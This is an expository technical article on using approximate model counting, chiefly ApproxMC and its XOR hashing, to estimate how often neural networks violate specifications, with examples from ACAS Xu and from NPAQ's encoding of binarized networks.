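# Approximate Model Counting for Measuring How Often Neural Networks Violate a Specification

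## What is a violation rate, and what does it mean to guarantee an estimate of one?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. It usually determines whether any input in a stated range makes a trained network break a requirement on its behaviour. Approximate model counting, from the neighbouring field of automated reasoning, is a family of algorithms that estimate how many solutions a logical formula has, within a stated error and with a stated confidence. Researchers have combined the two since about 2019, because how many inputs break the requirement often matters more than whether any do.

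*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) argues for measuring how often a network violates a property, rather than only checking whether it ever does. Training is random, and designers usually claim only that a system works with high probability, so the existence of some bad input is to be expected. For *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) generated small random networks and tested them all against the same property. Of two networks with two inputs each, one violated the property on 20.78% of inputs and the other on 68.05%. For two networks with five inputs each, they could only estimate the rates, as intervals of 8.42% to 13.2% and 91.73% to 96.23%. A standard verifier returns the same verdict for all four networks, which doesn't help anyone choose between them or tell whether another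 round of training has improved one.

### Specifications and rates

A specification has two parts, a precondition and an output condition. The precondition defines the set of inputs to consider, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. The output condition is what the network's output must satisfy on those inputs. Many verification papers, including Marzari and colleagues', write down the opposite of the desired condition, so that a "solution" is a violation. The network may be a classifier, but much of the interest is in neural policies, which map an observed state to an action such as a steering command.

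The violation rate is the number of inputs that meet the precondition and break the output condition, divided by the number that meet the precondition.

Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. On the input (1, 0), the hidden layer computes 5 and −1, the ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. The specification requires the output to be at least 0 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1, so (1, 0) is a violation, and a verifier can stop there. To get a rate, they check a grid of points spaced 0.01 apart across the square of possible inputs, 101 × 101 = 10,201 in all. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%.

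With real-valued inputs, the violation rate is strictly a ratio of areas or volumes, which the grid approximates. Marzari and colleagues don't consider this a practical limitation, since computers store numbers to finitely many digits. That is reasonable at full machine precision, but on a coarse grid, a violating region narrower than the spacing can fall between grid points and not be counted.

A plain count also treats every input as equally likely. Baluta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. For a network with n binary inputs, they divide the count by 2ⁿ to get the probability that a uniformly random input has the property. Any other distribution needs a weighted count, which they left for later work. A violation rate therefore depends on the precondition and the input distribution as well as the network, so it can change even when the network's weights stay the same.

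### ACAS Xu and the property φ2

ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision avoidance system, is the recurring benchmark in this literature. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made these networks a test case for verification. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all, and it scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best advisory. Each network covers one combination of the previous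 advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

Property φ2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. Its precondition is a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and an intruder speed of at most 60. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score; with so little danger about, it should never rank as the worst thing to do. Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict. They found a violating input for 35 and proved the property for one. (Marzari and colleagues put the number of violating networks at 34.)

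Katz and colleagues add that the violations were acceptable behaviour. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may do so again even when the intruder is distant. A violation is therefore a failure to meet the specification as written. Whether it is also dangerous depends on how good the specification is, and we can't determine that by measuring the rate more precisely.

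A violation rate shows how common violations are. At a confidence of at least 99%, Marzari and colleagues place the φ2 violation rate of one network between 2.35% and 5.22%, and that of another between 0% and 2.50%. These rates are shares of the φ2 box, which is tiny. If we take the widest input ranges that Katz and colleagues use for any property as the whole input space, the box covers about 8% of the distances, 5% of the own speeds and 5% of the intruder speeds, or roughly one part in 5,000 of the whole. A rate of 3% inside the box therefore amounts to about six inputs in a million across the whole space. The choice of guarantee starts to matter a great deal at rates that small.

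### From counting inputs to counting solutions

Model counting was developed for Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". These formulas are usually written in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. #SAT, or model counting, is the problem of counting how many assignments do. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives the example (p or not q) and (q or not p). This formula holds only when p and q are both true or both false, so the answer to SAT is yes and the answer to #SAT is 2.

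SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems. *Counting Problems* (Trevisan, 2010) shows that #SAT is #P-complete even when every clause has at most three terms (#3SAT), so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. There is good reason to think #SAT is much harder than SAT. By Toda's theorem, a single call to a #P solver is enough to efficiently solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of problem classes built on top of NP. *Approximate Model Counting*, a survey by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, puts this theorem at the centre of its discussion of the field's complexity.

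Networks run into the same difficulty because a network can be built to compute any given formula. Katz and colleagues used this construction to prove that ordinary verification is NP-complete. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with terms a, b and c, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which takes one ReLU. This gives 0 when all the terms are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only when every clause holds.

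When this construction is applied to the formula above, setting p and q both to 1 makes the terms of each clause sum to 1, so each clause yields 1 and the output is 2. With p = 1 and q = 0, the first clause yields 1 and the second yields 0, so the output is 1. If the specification is "on inputs from {0, 1}, the output must stay below 2", the violations are exactly the two solutions of the formula, and the violation rate is 2 out of 4. A translation that preserves the number of solutions in this way is called a parsimonious reduction, and it carries the hardness of #3SAT over to networks. Marzari and colleagues conclude from this reduction that computing an exact violation count is #P-complete.

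Exact counting is also #P-hard (at least as hard as everything in #P) for binarized neural networks, a simpler kind whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Baluta and colleagues prove this using the fact that a single neuron can compute an "or". If −1 means false and +1 means true, the sum of m terms is −m when every term is false and at least −m + 2 otherwise, so a threshold between those two values detects whether any term is true. The printed proof needs two small repairs, neither of which changes the result. It sets the threshold at −m, which every input passes, and it gives each occurrence of a variable its own network input, when the count requires one input per variable.

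Computing the violation rate exactly is still hard in the worst case when a network has few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves #P-completeness for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only three units wide. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends #P-hardness to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. All of these results concern the worst case, and a network trained to steer an aircraft may be easier to analyze because it isn't constructed to encode a logic problem. But the results rule out an exact method that is fast on every network, unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

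### Three kinds of guarantee

The remaining option is to estimate the true violation rate, r. How useful an estimate is depends on the guarantee that comes with it. The table describes three kinds of guarantee and applies each to two rates, one in a million and the 87.7% from the small example.

| Guarantee | Promise | If r = 0.000001 | If r = 0.877 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, with ε = 0.8 | With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between r/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)r | 0.00000056 to 0.0000018 | 0.487 to 1 |
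| Additive, with η = 0.01 | With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within η of r | 0 to 0.010001 | 0.867 to 0.887 |
| Certain bounds | r lies between L and U, with no chance of error | Any L and U that enclose r, such as 0 and 0.02 | Any L and U that enclose r, such as 0.85 and 0.90 |

A customary value is ε = 0.8, which means the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Chakraborty and colleagues use this tolerance to describe what the leading counters could do in 2019.

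The additive guarantee is close to useless for the rare violation. Estimates of 0 and 1% both satisfy it, even though 1% is ten thousand times too high, and a user who gets 0 can conclude only that the rate is at most 1%. The multiplicative guarantee gives the order of magnitude of the same rate. At 87.7%, the additive guarantee is more informative, because an error of one percentage point is excellent, while a factor of 1.8 allows anything from about half to all of the inputs. So neither guarantee is always stronger. The multiplicative one is worth the extra computation when violations are rare, as one hopes they are in a system that is supposed to be safe.

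When bounds are certain, their width is not fixed in advance. Branch and bound, the technique behind tools such as *BaB-prob* (2025), splits the problem into pieces and resolves them one by one, and the gap between L and U shrinks as the computation runs. If stopped early, it may leave bounds of 0 and 0.02, which are correct but not very informative. A lower bound above zero proves that a violation exists, and an upper bound of zero proves that none does, so closing the gap completely is at least as hard as ordinary verification. The certainty also depends on a correct implementation. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, with safeguards against rounding error, but said that the safeguards did not guarantee soundness.

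### Why one guarantee is cheap and another is not

Suppose a program could take any network and any specification and, in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the size of the problem), return a multiplicative estimate of the violation count with high probability. That program could also decide SAT, using a network built from the formula. If the formula has no solution, the true count is 0, and a correct estimate must be 0 because no other number is within any factor of 0. If the formula has a solution, the true count is at least 1, and a correct estimate must be at least 1/(1 + ε), which is more than 0. Checking whether the estimate is zero therefore decides SAT with high probability. This holds for any ε, so even a program accurate only to within a factor of a thousand would be enough.

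Such a program would occasionally report a solution where there is none. We can correct this by fixing the variables one at a time, asking the program at each step whether a solution remains, and checking the finished assignment against the formula. The corrected procedure answers "yes" only when it has a verified solution, so its only possible error is a wrong "no". RP is the class of problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with only this kind of error. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so the program would show that NP = RP. Whether NP = RP is a long-standing unresolved question, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. Baluta and colleagues conclude that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time scheme, including Monte Carlo methods, can give multiplicative estimates for all binarized networks.

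The difficulty lies in distinguishing zero solutions from one. Finding a solution is trivial for formulas in the opposite format, disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of "and"s. Counting their solutions exactly is still #P-hard, but Karp and Luby gave an efficient multiplicative estimate in 1983, as Gopalan, Meka and Reingold (2012) recount in *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm*.

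The argument also doesn't rule out programs that are fast on many instances and slow on others. Trevisan proves that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that settles any SAT question in one step, can compute a multiplicative estimate in polynomial time. Trevisan also states that approximate counting is easier than exact counting unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Modern SAT solvers can substitute for the oracle on many practical formulas. Approximate model counters randomly divide a formula's solutions into small cells and use a SAT solver to count the solutions in one cell.

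An additive estimate of the rate needs none of this. One can draw inputs at random from the precondition, run the network on each, and take the share that violate the output condition. Gopalan and colleagues call the corresponding method for formulas trivial. The number of draws depends only on η and δ, not on how many input variables the network has. The method only requires a way to draw inputs that meet the precondition, which is easy when the precondition is a box but can be hard when it is a complicated formula. This is consistent with the argument about NP and RP, because an additive estimate does not have to distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one.

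Chakraborty and colleagues make the opposite claim, that additive approximation is hard, but they mean additive error on the count rather than the rate. With 100 binary inputs, their hardness result covers errors of up to 2⁴⁸ solutions, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, while an error of 0.01 on the rate allows the count to be off by about 10²⁸. The distinction disappears for multiplicative error, because dividing the count and its estimate by the same total does not change their ratio.

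Random sampling can also give a multiplicative guarantee, but the number of samples it needs grows as one over the fraction being measured (derived in lecture notes from the University of Washington). A violation rate of one in a million requires millions of runs of the network, which is manageable for a network the size of ACAS Xu. If only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰ violates the specification, sampling requires more than 10³⁰ runs.

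## How does an approximate model counter work?

Random sampling fails on very rare solutions because almost every draw misses them. An approximate model counter instead uses a SAT solver to search for solutions. To keep the search short, it counts only a small random share of them and scales up the result. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, the best-known such tool. ApproxMC gives the multiplicative guarantee, and the user chooses ε and δ.

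### Counting one cell

The counter divides up the solutions with XOR constraints. An XOR constraint covers some of the variables and requires an odd number of them to be true, or an even number. To make a random one, the counter includes each variable with probability one half and chooses odd or even with equal probability. Every assignment has a one-in-two chance of satisfying the constraint, so adding it to the formula removes about half of the solutions. A set of m such constraints divides the solutions among 2ᵐ cells, one for each pattern of odd and even, and keeps one cell at random. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), which applies the idea to optimization, traces it to Valiant's work on formulas with a unique solution.

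Suppose that 70,000 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 assignments to 20 variables satisfy a formula, and the counter has to estimate this number. Ten random XORs divide the assignments into 1,024 cells with about 68 solutions each. The counter runs a SAT solver on the formula and the XORs together to find the solutions in one cell. Each time the solver finds a solution, the counter adds a clause that rules it out and runs the solver again, until no solutions are left. If the cell has 61 solutions, the estimate is 61 × 1,024 = 62,464, which is 11% too low.

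The counter finds the right number of XORs by trial. It sets a threshold, which is 73 solutions when ε = 0.8, and stops listing solutions once it has found that many. It then chooses the smallest number of XORs that leaves fewer solutions than the threshold. In the example, nine XORs would leave about 137 solutions, so the solver would almost always reach the threshold. Ten would leave about 68, but by chance the cell sometimes still holds 73 or more. The counter then tries eleven XORs, which leave about 34.

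If the original formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, the counter lists them all and returns the exact count. It can therefore distinguish a formula with no solutions from one with a single solution, which random sampling can't do.

### Why one cell can stand for all of them

The estimate is accurate only if the chosen cell holds close to the average number of solutions per cell. Solutions to real formulas are often similar, so one concern is that they would end up in the same cell.

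Random XORs prevent this. Any two different assignments differ in at least one variable, say x, which is true in the first and false in the second. If we toss all the coins for an XOR except the one that decides whether to include x, we already know whether the second assignment satisfies the XOR, because x is false there and including it wouldn't change the number of true variables. The last coin then determines whether the first assignment satisfies it, and both outcomes are equally likely. Knowing where one assignment landed therefore doesn't help us predict where the other did. This property is called pairwise independence, and *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves it this way.

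Pairwise independence is enough to control the variance. If there are N solutions, each lands in the chosen cell with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the cell holds N/2ᵐ on average. The variance of the cell count is the sum of the individual solutions' variances plus a covariance term for every pair. Pairwise independence makes every covariance term zero, so the variance is N × (1/2ᵐ) × (1 − 1/2ᵐ), which is less than the average. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) uses this bound. With an average of 68, the standard deviation is at most about 8.

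Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance to bound the chance of a large error. The estimate is one cell's count multiplied by 1,024, so it has the same percentage error as the cell's count. An estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.8 therefore comes from a cell with 44% fewer solutions than average. In the example, the chance that the count in a cell with ten XORs is at least 44% above or below average is at most about 7%.

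The independence doesn't extend to groups of four assignments. If one assignment is the variable-by-variable XOR of three others, the cells of those three determine its cell. We therefore can't use bounds that assume full independence to show that large errors are exponentially unlikely. ApproxMC instead gets its high confidence by repeating the procedure.

### The threshold and the number of runs

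Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2016), in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference*, changed both the threshold and the number of runs. In the table, the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and n is the number of variables.

| | 2013 version | 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2⌈3√e (1 + 1/ε)²⌉ | 1 + 9.84 (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) (1 + 1/ε)² |
| Threshold for ε = 0.8 | 52 | 73 |
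| Number of runs | ⌈35 log₂(3/δ)⌉ | ⌈17 log₂(3/δ)⌉ |
| Runs for δ = 0.1 by this formula | 172 | 84 |
| Runs for δ = 0.1 by exact calculation | 41 | 21 |
| Cells checked in each run | up to about n | about log₂ n |

(Several later papers print the 2016 threshold without the leading 1, but the value of 73 that the tool uses includes it.)

Both thresholds contain the factor (1 + 1/ε)², so precise estimates take a lot of computation. Lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the 2016 threshold from 73 to 1,300, and the solver may have to find that many solutions in every cell it checks. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the formula or on the number of solutions.

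A single run fails more often than the 7% above suggests, because the counter chooses the number of XORs based on the sizes of the cells. In the example, a run can fail in four ways. It can stop far too early, at eight XORs or fewer. It can stop at nine, or at ten, because the cell happens to be unusually empty. Or it can reach eleven and find a cell that is much too empty or too full. For ε up to 1, Tan and colleagues bound the chances of these failures at 1/62.5, 1/20.68, 1/10.84 and 1/4.92, in that order, whatever the true count. The bounds add up to 36%, so a run fails at most 36% of the time.

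ApproxMC therefore repeats the whole procedure with fresh XORs and returns the median of the estimates. With an odd number of runs, the median can be wrong only if more than half of the runs are wrong. If each of nine runs has a 36% chance of being wrong, there is a 19% chance that five or more are wrong, so nine runs are enough for δ = 0.2. Higher confidence requires more runs, but the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The closed formulas in the table overstate how many runs are needed, and the software calculates the smallest sufficient number directly.

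### Why rare solutions are no harder to count

The 2013 version tried one XOR, then two, then three and so on, drawing a fresh set each time. The 2016 version draws a single list of XORs at the start of a run and always uses the first m of them. Each further XOR can only remove solutions from the cell, so if the first 16 XORs leave too few, the first 20 do as well. The counter therefore doesn't have to try every number. In the example, it could try 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 XORs, narrow the answer to between 8 and 16, and keep halving that range. In later runs it starts from the number that worked last time. Chakraborty and colleagues found the new version 10 to 100 times as fast as the old one.

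The total number of solver calls grows in proportion to log n × log(1/δ) / ε², which doesn't depend on the fraction of assignments that are solutions. If the same 70,000 solutions lay among 2¹⁰⁰ assignments instead of 2²⁰, random sampling would need about 2 × 10²⁵ draws, on average, to find one. ApproxMC would still use about ten XORs and find about 68 solutions in a cell, and the search for the right number of XORs would take only a few more steps.

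The counter needs more XORs when solutions are common than when they are rare. If half of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments were solutions, it would need 93 XORs to get a cell below the threshold, while a few hundred random draws would give a good estimate. The counter is therefore better suited to rare solutions, and random sampling to common ones.

This bound applies to the number of calls, not the running time. Each call is a SAT problem, and every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) reports that ApproxMC made 334 solver calls in 1.5 seconds, or about 5 milliseconds per call, on one formula from a model counting competition. On a formula that encoded a robustness question about a binarized neural network, a newer version made only 3 calls, which took 54 seconds. For networks, the difficulty of each call can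 therefore affect the running time far more than the number of calls does.

### Why XORs are hard for SAT solvers

Part of the difficulty is that SAT solvers work on clauses, and XORs translate badly into clauses. The XOR of x and y, which means "exactly one of x and y is true", takes two clauses, (x or y) and (not x or not y). An XOR of k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses unless the translation introduces extra variables, so an XOR of ten variables takes 512. An XOR also gives a solver little information during its search, because it remains undecided until every variable in it has a value, whereas a single true term satisfies a clause.

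Modern SAT solvers also struggle with parity constraints for a theoretical reason. They rely on resolution, which combines two clauses to derive a third, and *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) points out that parity constraints are fundamentally difficult for resolution. A set of XORs alone is a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly, but the problem becomes hard when XORs are mixed with ordinary clauses in a CNF-XOR formula.

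ApproxMC uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver built for formulas that mix clauses and XORs. CryptoMiniSat stores each XOR as an equation and can add equations together, alongside its usual reasoning about clauses. It also reuses what it learned in one call during the next, which saves a lot of work because successive calls in ApproxMC are nearly identical.

Another remedy is to make the XORs shorter. Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, note that the standard construction gives an XOR n/2 variables on average, and that solvers slow down as XORs get longer. Including each variable with a probability below one half makes the XORs shorter, but it also weakens the independence. If two solutions differ in only one variable, an XOR can separate them only by including that variable. With an inclusion probability of 10%, an XOR fails to separate them 90%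 of the time. Groups of similar solutions then tend to share a cell, so the cell counts vary more.

XORs can't be shortened arbitrarily. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) criticizes earlier experiments that used XORs of one, two and four variables, lengths for which the accompanying proofs do not hold. Chakraborty and colleagues observed in 2016 that the short-XOR methods of the time had some theoretical guarantees, but not (ε, δ) guarantees. Meel and Akshay design sparser XORs by replacing pairwise independence with a weaker condition that they call concentrated hashing.

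### Projected counting

Often we want to count assignments to only some of the variables. Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020), in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, define the projected count of a formula on a set of variables P as the number of assignments to P that can be extended to a full solution by choosing values for the other variables. For example, the formula (p or q) has three solutions, but its projected count on p is 2, because p can be true or false in a solution and the two solutions in which p is true count once. The paper also shows how to turn weighted counts into ordinary ones by adding variables.

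Measuring a neural network's violation rate requires projected counting because the rate concerns only inputs, while the formula that encodes the network also has many variables for intermediate values. ApproxMC handles projection with two changes that leave its guarantee the same. It draws its XORs over the variables in P, and after finding a solution, it rules out every solution with the same values on P.

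Projection also shortens the XORs. If a formula has 50,000 variables and 100 of them are inputs, a random XOR over the inputs has 50 variables on average instead of 25,000. For an ordinary count, a preprocessing program called Arjun can often shorten the XORs in a similar way by finding a small set of variables that determines all the others. But Pote and colleagues switched it off for their neural network formulas because it slowed the counter down significantly.

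### Fewer runs and looser estimates

The first version of ApproxMC handled formulas with up to 33,000 variables, at ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.1. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with an exact counter on the 95 formulas that the exact counter could finish. All 95 estimates were within the permitted factor of 1.75, and the overall error was about 4%. By 2019, according to a survey by Chakraborty and colleagues, the leading counters could handle formulas with half a million variables in under two hours, with at least 99% confidence that the estimate was within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. An entry based on the fourth version, ApproxMC4, won the Model Counting Competition in 2022.

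The core algorithm changed little between 2016 and 2023, and high confidence still required many runs. At ε = 0.8, going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 increased the number of runs from 21 to 117. Yang and Meel reduced the number of runs by analyzing more closely how the median can be wrong. The median is too low only if more than half of the runs are too low, and likewise for too high, so errors in opposite directions don't combine to make it wrong. In their analysis of the old algorithm, a run has at most a 17% chance of being too high and at most a 36% chance of being too low.

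They therefore round up small cell counts. When ε = 0.8, their algorithm treats any cell with fewer than about 35 solutions as if it had 35. Suppose a run in the example reaches eleven XORs, where the average cell has 34 solutions, but finds only 15. Without rounding, the estimate would be 15 × 2,048 = 30,720, which is too low by more than a factor of 1.8. With rounding, it is about 72,000, close to the true 70,000. Rounding lowers the bound on the chance of a low estimate from 36% to 16%. The number of runs falls from 21 to 5 for δ = 0.1 and from 117 to 19 for δ = 0.001.

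Yang and Meel tested this on 1,890 formulas, with δ = 0.001 and a time limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. ApproxMC4 solved 998 and the new version solved 1,202. On the formulas that both solved, the new version was 4.68 times as fast on average. Its estimates differed from the exact counts by an average of 10%, while the guarantee allowed up to 80%.

A later version, ApproxMC7, saves time by accepting a much looser estimate. Pote and colleagues set the threshold to one, so a single solver call determines whether a cell contains enough solutions, which now means at least one. The algorithm finds the largest number of XORs that still leaves a solution and multiplies the corresponding number of cells by a constant. This works for any ε above 1. They tested it at ε = 13, which allows the estimate to be off by up to a factor of 14. For a formula with about 13,000 variables, the standard algorithm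 needs up to 336 solver calls at this tolerance, and ApproxMC7 needs 17.

With δ = 0.2 and a limit of 100 seconds per formula, ApproxMC7 solved 1,072 of 2,247 formulas, while ApproxMC6, the version with rounding, solved 801. On one of the test formulas from neural network verification, ApproxMC7 took 29 seconds and 5 calls, compared with 77 seconds and 83 calls for ApproxMC6. Pote and colleagues could compare 698 estimates with an exact count, and 6% of these were off by more than a factor of 14, below the 20% that δ permits.

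A factor of 14 is coarse, but it may be enough when violations are rare. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimate should fall between about 7 in 100 million and 14 in a million. That is precise enough to tell whether the rate is below one in a thousand, but not to choose between two networks whose rates differ by a factor of two.

### Certified counts

All these guarantees depend on the software being correct. In Yang and Meel's experiments, four estimates fell slightly outside the permitted range because of a bug in Arjun. Such an error is hard to detect without an exact count for comparison.

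Tan and colleagues addressed this with a system that combines a proof about the algorithm with a check on every run. They proved the algorithm's (ε, δ) guarantee once in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof by computer. The proof covers the independence of random XORs, the 36% bound for a single run and the effect of taking the median. It assumes a source of truly random bits, which no check on a single run could confirm.

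For each run, a modified version of ApproxMC produces a certificate, and a separate program called CertCheck examines it. CertCheck receives the same random bits as the counter, so it can reconstruct the XORs for itself. For every repetition, the certificate states the number of XORs, m, and CertCheck confirms two things:

- With m − 1 XORs, the cell has at least as many solutions as the threshold. The certificate lists enough of them, and CertCheck tests each one against the formula and the XORs.
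- With m XORs, the cell has fewer solutions than the threshold. The certificate lists them, and a separate verified program checks a proof that no others exist.

CertCheck doesn't need to check how the counter searched for m, so most of the counter's solver calls need no proof. Each repetition needs only one proof that no further solutions exist, for a total of nine proofs when δ = 0.2. If a bug in the counter produces an invalid certificate, CertCheck reports an error instead of a count. Even if the counter is faulty, the probability that CertCheck accepts a count outside the permitted range is at most δ.

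Producing certificates adds little overhead. On 1,896 test formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, ApproxMC solved 1,211 and the certificate-producing version solved 1,202. Checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average. CertCheck fully verified 1,018 of the 1,202 certificates (84.7%), ran out of memory on 138 and ran out of time on 46. A new proof format with built-in steps for XORs greatly increased the number it could verify. With the three existing methods for checking CNF-XOR proofs, CertCheck verified only 527 to 623 certificates.

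The project also uncovered several errors. CryptoMiniSat had a bug in its handling of XORs that the developers' routine random testing had missed. ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds could send it into an infinite loop. One bound in the original written proof holds only for ε up to 1, but the proof omitted this condition. Tan and colleagues fixed the software errors in the tools.

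The certified version doesn't include the latest speed improvements, Arjun and the rounding technique, which Tan and colleagues left for future work. A counter that uses both solves 1,787 of the same 1,896 formulas. A certificate covers only the formula that the counter receives, not the translation of a network into that formula.

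## What happened when neural networks were turned into formulas and counted?

A model counter needs a Boolean formula, but most neural networks compute with real numbers. Baluta and colleagues therefore chose binarized networks, in which every weight and every signal between layers is −1 or +1. Their tool, NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), translates a trained binarized network and a specification into one CNF formula. It then runs ApproxMC3 to estimate how many inputs satisfy the formula.

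### From a neuron to a constraint

A binarized neuron multiplies each input by its weight, then adds up the results and a bias. It then rescales the sum using four constants from training, a step known as batch normalization. Finally, it outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The bias and the four constants are real numbers, but they only shift the threshold at which the neuron outputs +1.

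Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has three inputs, weights of +1 and a bias of −2. Batch normalization adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2. The neuron therefore outputs +1 when

0.8 × (x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. The inputs here are −1 or +1. To get Boolean variables, NPAQ replaces each x with 2x − 1, where the new x is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The condition becomes 2(x1 + x2 + x3) − 3 ≥ −0.87, or x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.065. The left side is a whole number, so the neuron is on exactly when

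x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2.

Rounding the threshold of 1.065 up to 2 doesn't change the result, and it leaves no real numbers in the constraint. Every neuron in the network reduces to a cardinality constraint, which has the form "at least c of these n variables are on." If a weight is −1, the constraint counts that input when it is off. In the output layer, NPAQ compares the scores of each pair of classes, and the winner is the class that scores at least as high as every other. This first step resembles the encoding in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, which was the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network.

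The second step turns the cardinality constraints into clauses. For "at least 2 of 3", three clauses are enough: (x1 or x2), (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3). But for "at least c of n", this method needs a clause for every group of n − c + 1 inputs, so "at least 50 of 100" would take about 10²⁹ clauses. NPAQ instead uses a sorting circuit, which puts all the "on" values first, so that its c-th output is on exactly when at least c inputs are on. The number of clauses for one neuron grows roughly in proportion to its number of inputs, and the whole formula grows in proportion to the size of the network.

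### Keeping the count right

The sorting circuits introduce extra variables for their intermediate results. For ordinary verification, the new formula only needs to preserve satisfiability, meaning it has a solution exactly when the original does, but this is not enough for counting.

The smallest sorting circuit, a comparator, shows why. It takes two inputs, x1 and x3, and puts them in order: y1 is the larger and y2 the smaller. The encoding uses three clauses:

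- If x1 is off, y2 is off.
- If x3 is off, y2 is off.
- If x1 and x3 are both off, y1 is off.

To express x1 + x3 ≥ 2, the formula requires y2 to be on, which forces both inputs on. No clause then fixes y1, so the formula has two solutions, one with y1 on and one with y1 off, while the constraint has only one. A SAT solver would still correctly answer "yes", but a model counter would report 2 instead of 1. The projected count on x1 and x3 is correct, at 1.

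Dividing the plain count by two doesn't correct it, because the extra solutions are spread unevenly. Suppose we instead express x1 + x3 ≥ 1 by requiring y1 to be on. Three input pairs satisfy this constraint, but the formula has four solutions, because y2 is free when both inputs are on and fixed when only one is.

Baluta and colleagues call an encoding equi-witnessable if it meets two conditions. First, for every solution of the original, some choice of the extra variables gives a solution of the encoding. Second, every solution of the encoding gives a solution of the original when we delete the extra variables. The first condition ensures that the encoding loses no solutions and the second that it invents none. Projection removes the duplicates, so the projected count equals the original count. (The published version calls this property equicardinality.)

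If two encodings have this property and share only original variables, joining them with "and" gives an encoding that also has it. Baluta and colleagues can therefore prove the property for one kind of constraint at a time and combine the pieces to encode the whole network.

The three comparator clauses can force outputs off but never on. This is enough for a constraint that has to hold, but a hidden neuron must also switch on whenever enough of its inputs are on, so its encoding also needs clauses in the opposite direction. NPAQ links each neuron to its constraint in both directions, so the network's inputs determine the value of every neuron.

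### How large a network NPAQ could count

Baluta and colleagues trained networks on two standard datasets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, which they shrank to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. The UCI Adult dataset contains census records, which they converted to 66 binary features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used four architectures with one to three hidden layers and saved several networks at different stages of training, for a total of 84. The digit networks have between 6,280 and 51,410 weights and biases. (The published version gives a range of 4,692 to 53,010, which includes the batch normalization constants and the smaller income networks.)

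They produced 1,056 formulas from these networks, of which 960 were about robustness, 60 about trojan attacks and 36 about fairness. NPAQ had 24 hours for each formula on one processor core, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. It solved 1,025 of them (97.1%), most within 12 hours. Writing a formula took at most a minute, so the counting took nearly all the time. The largest formulas it could handle had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2020) later contributed formulas of this kind to a set of model counting benchmarks.

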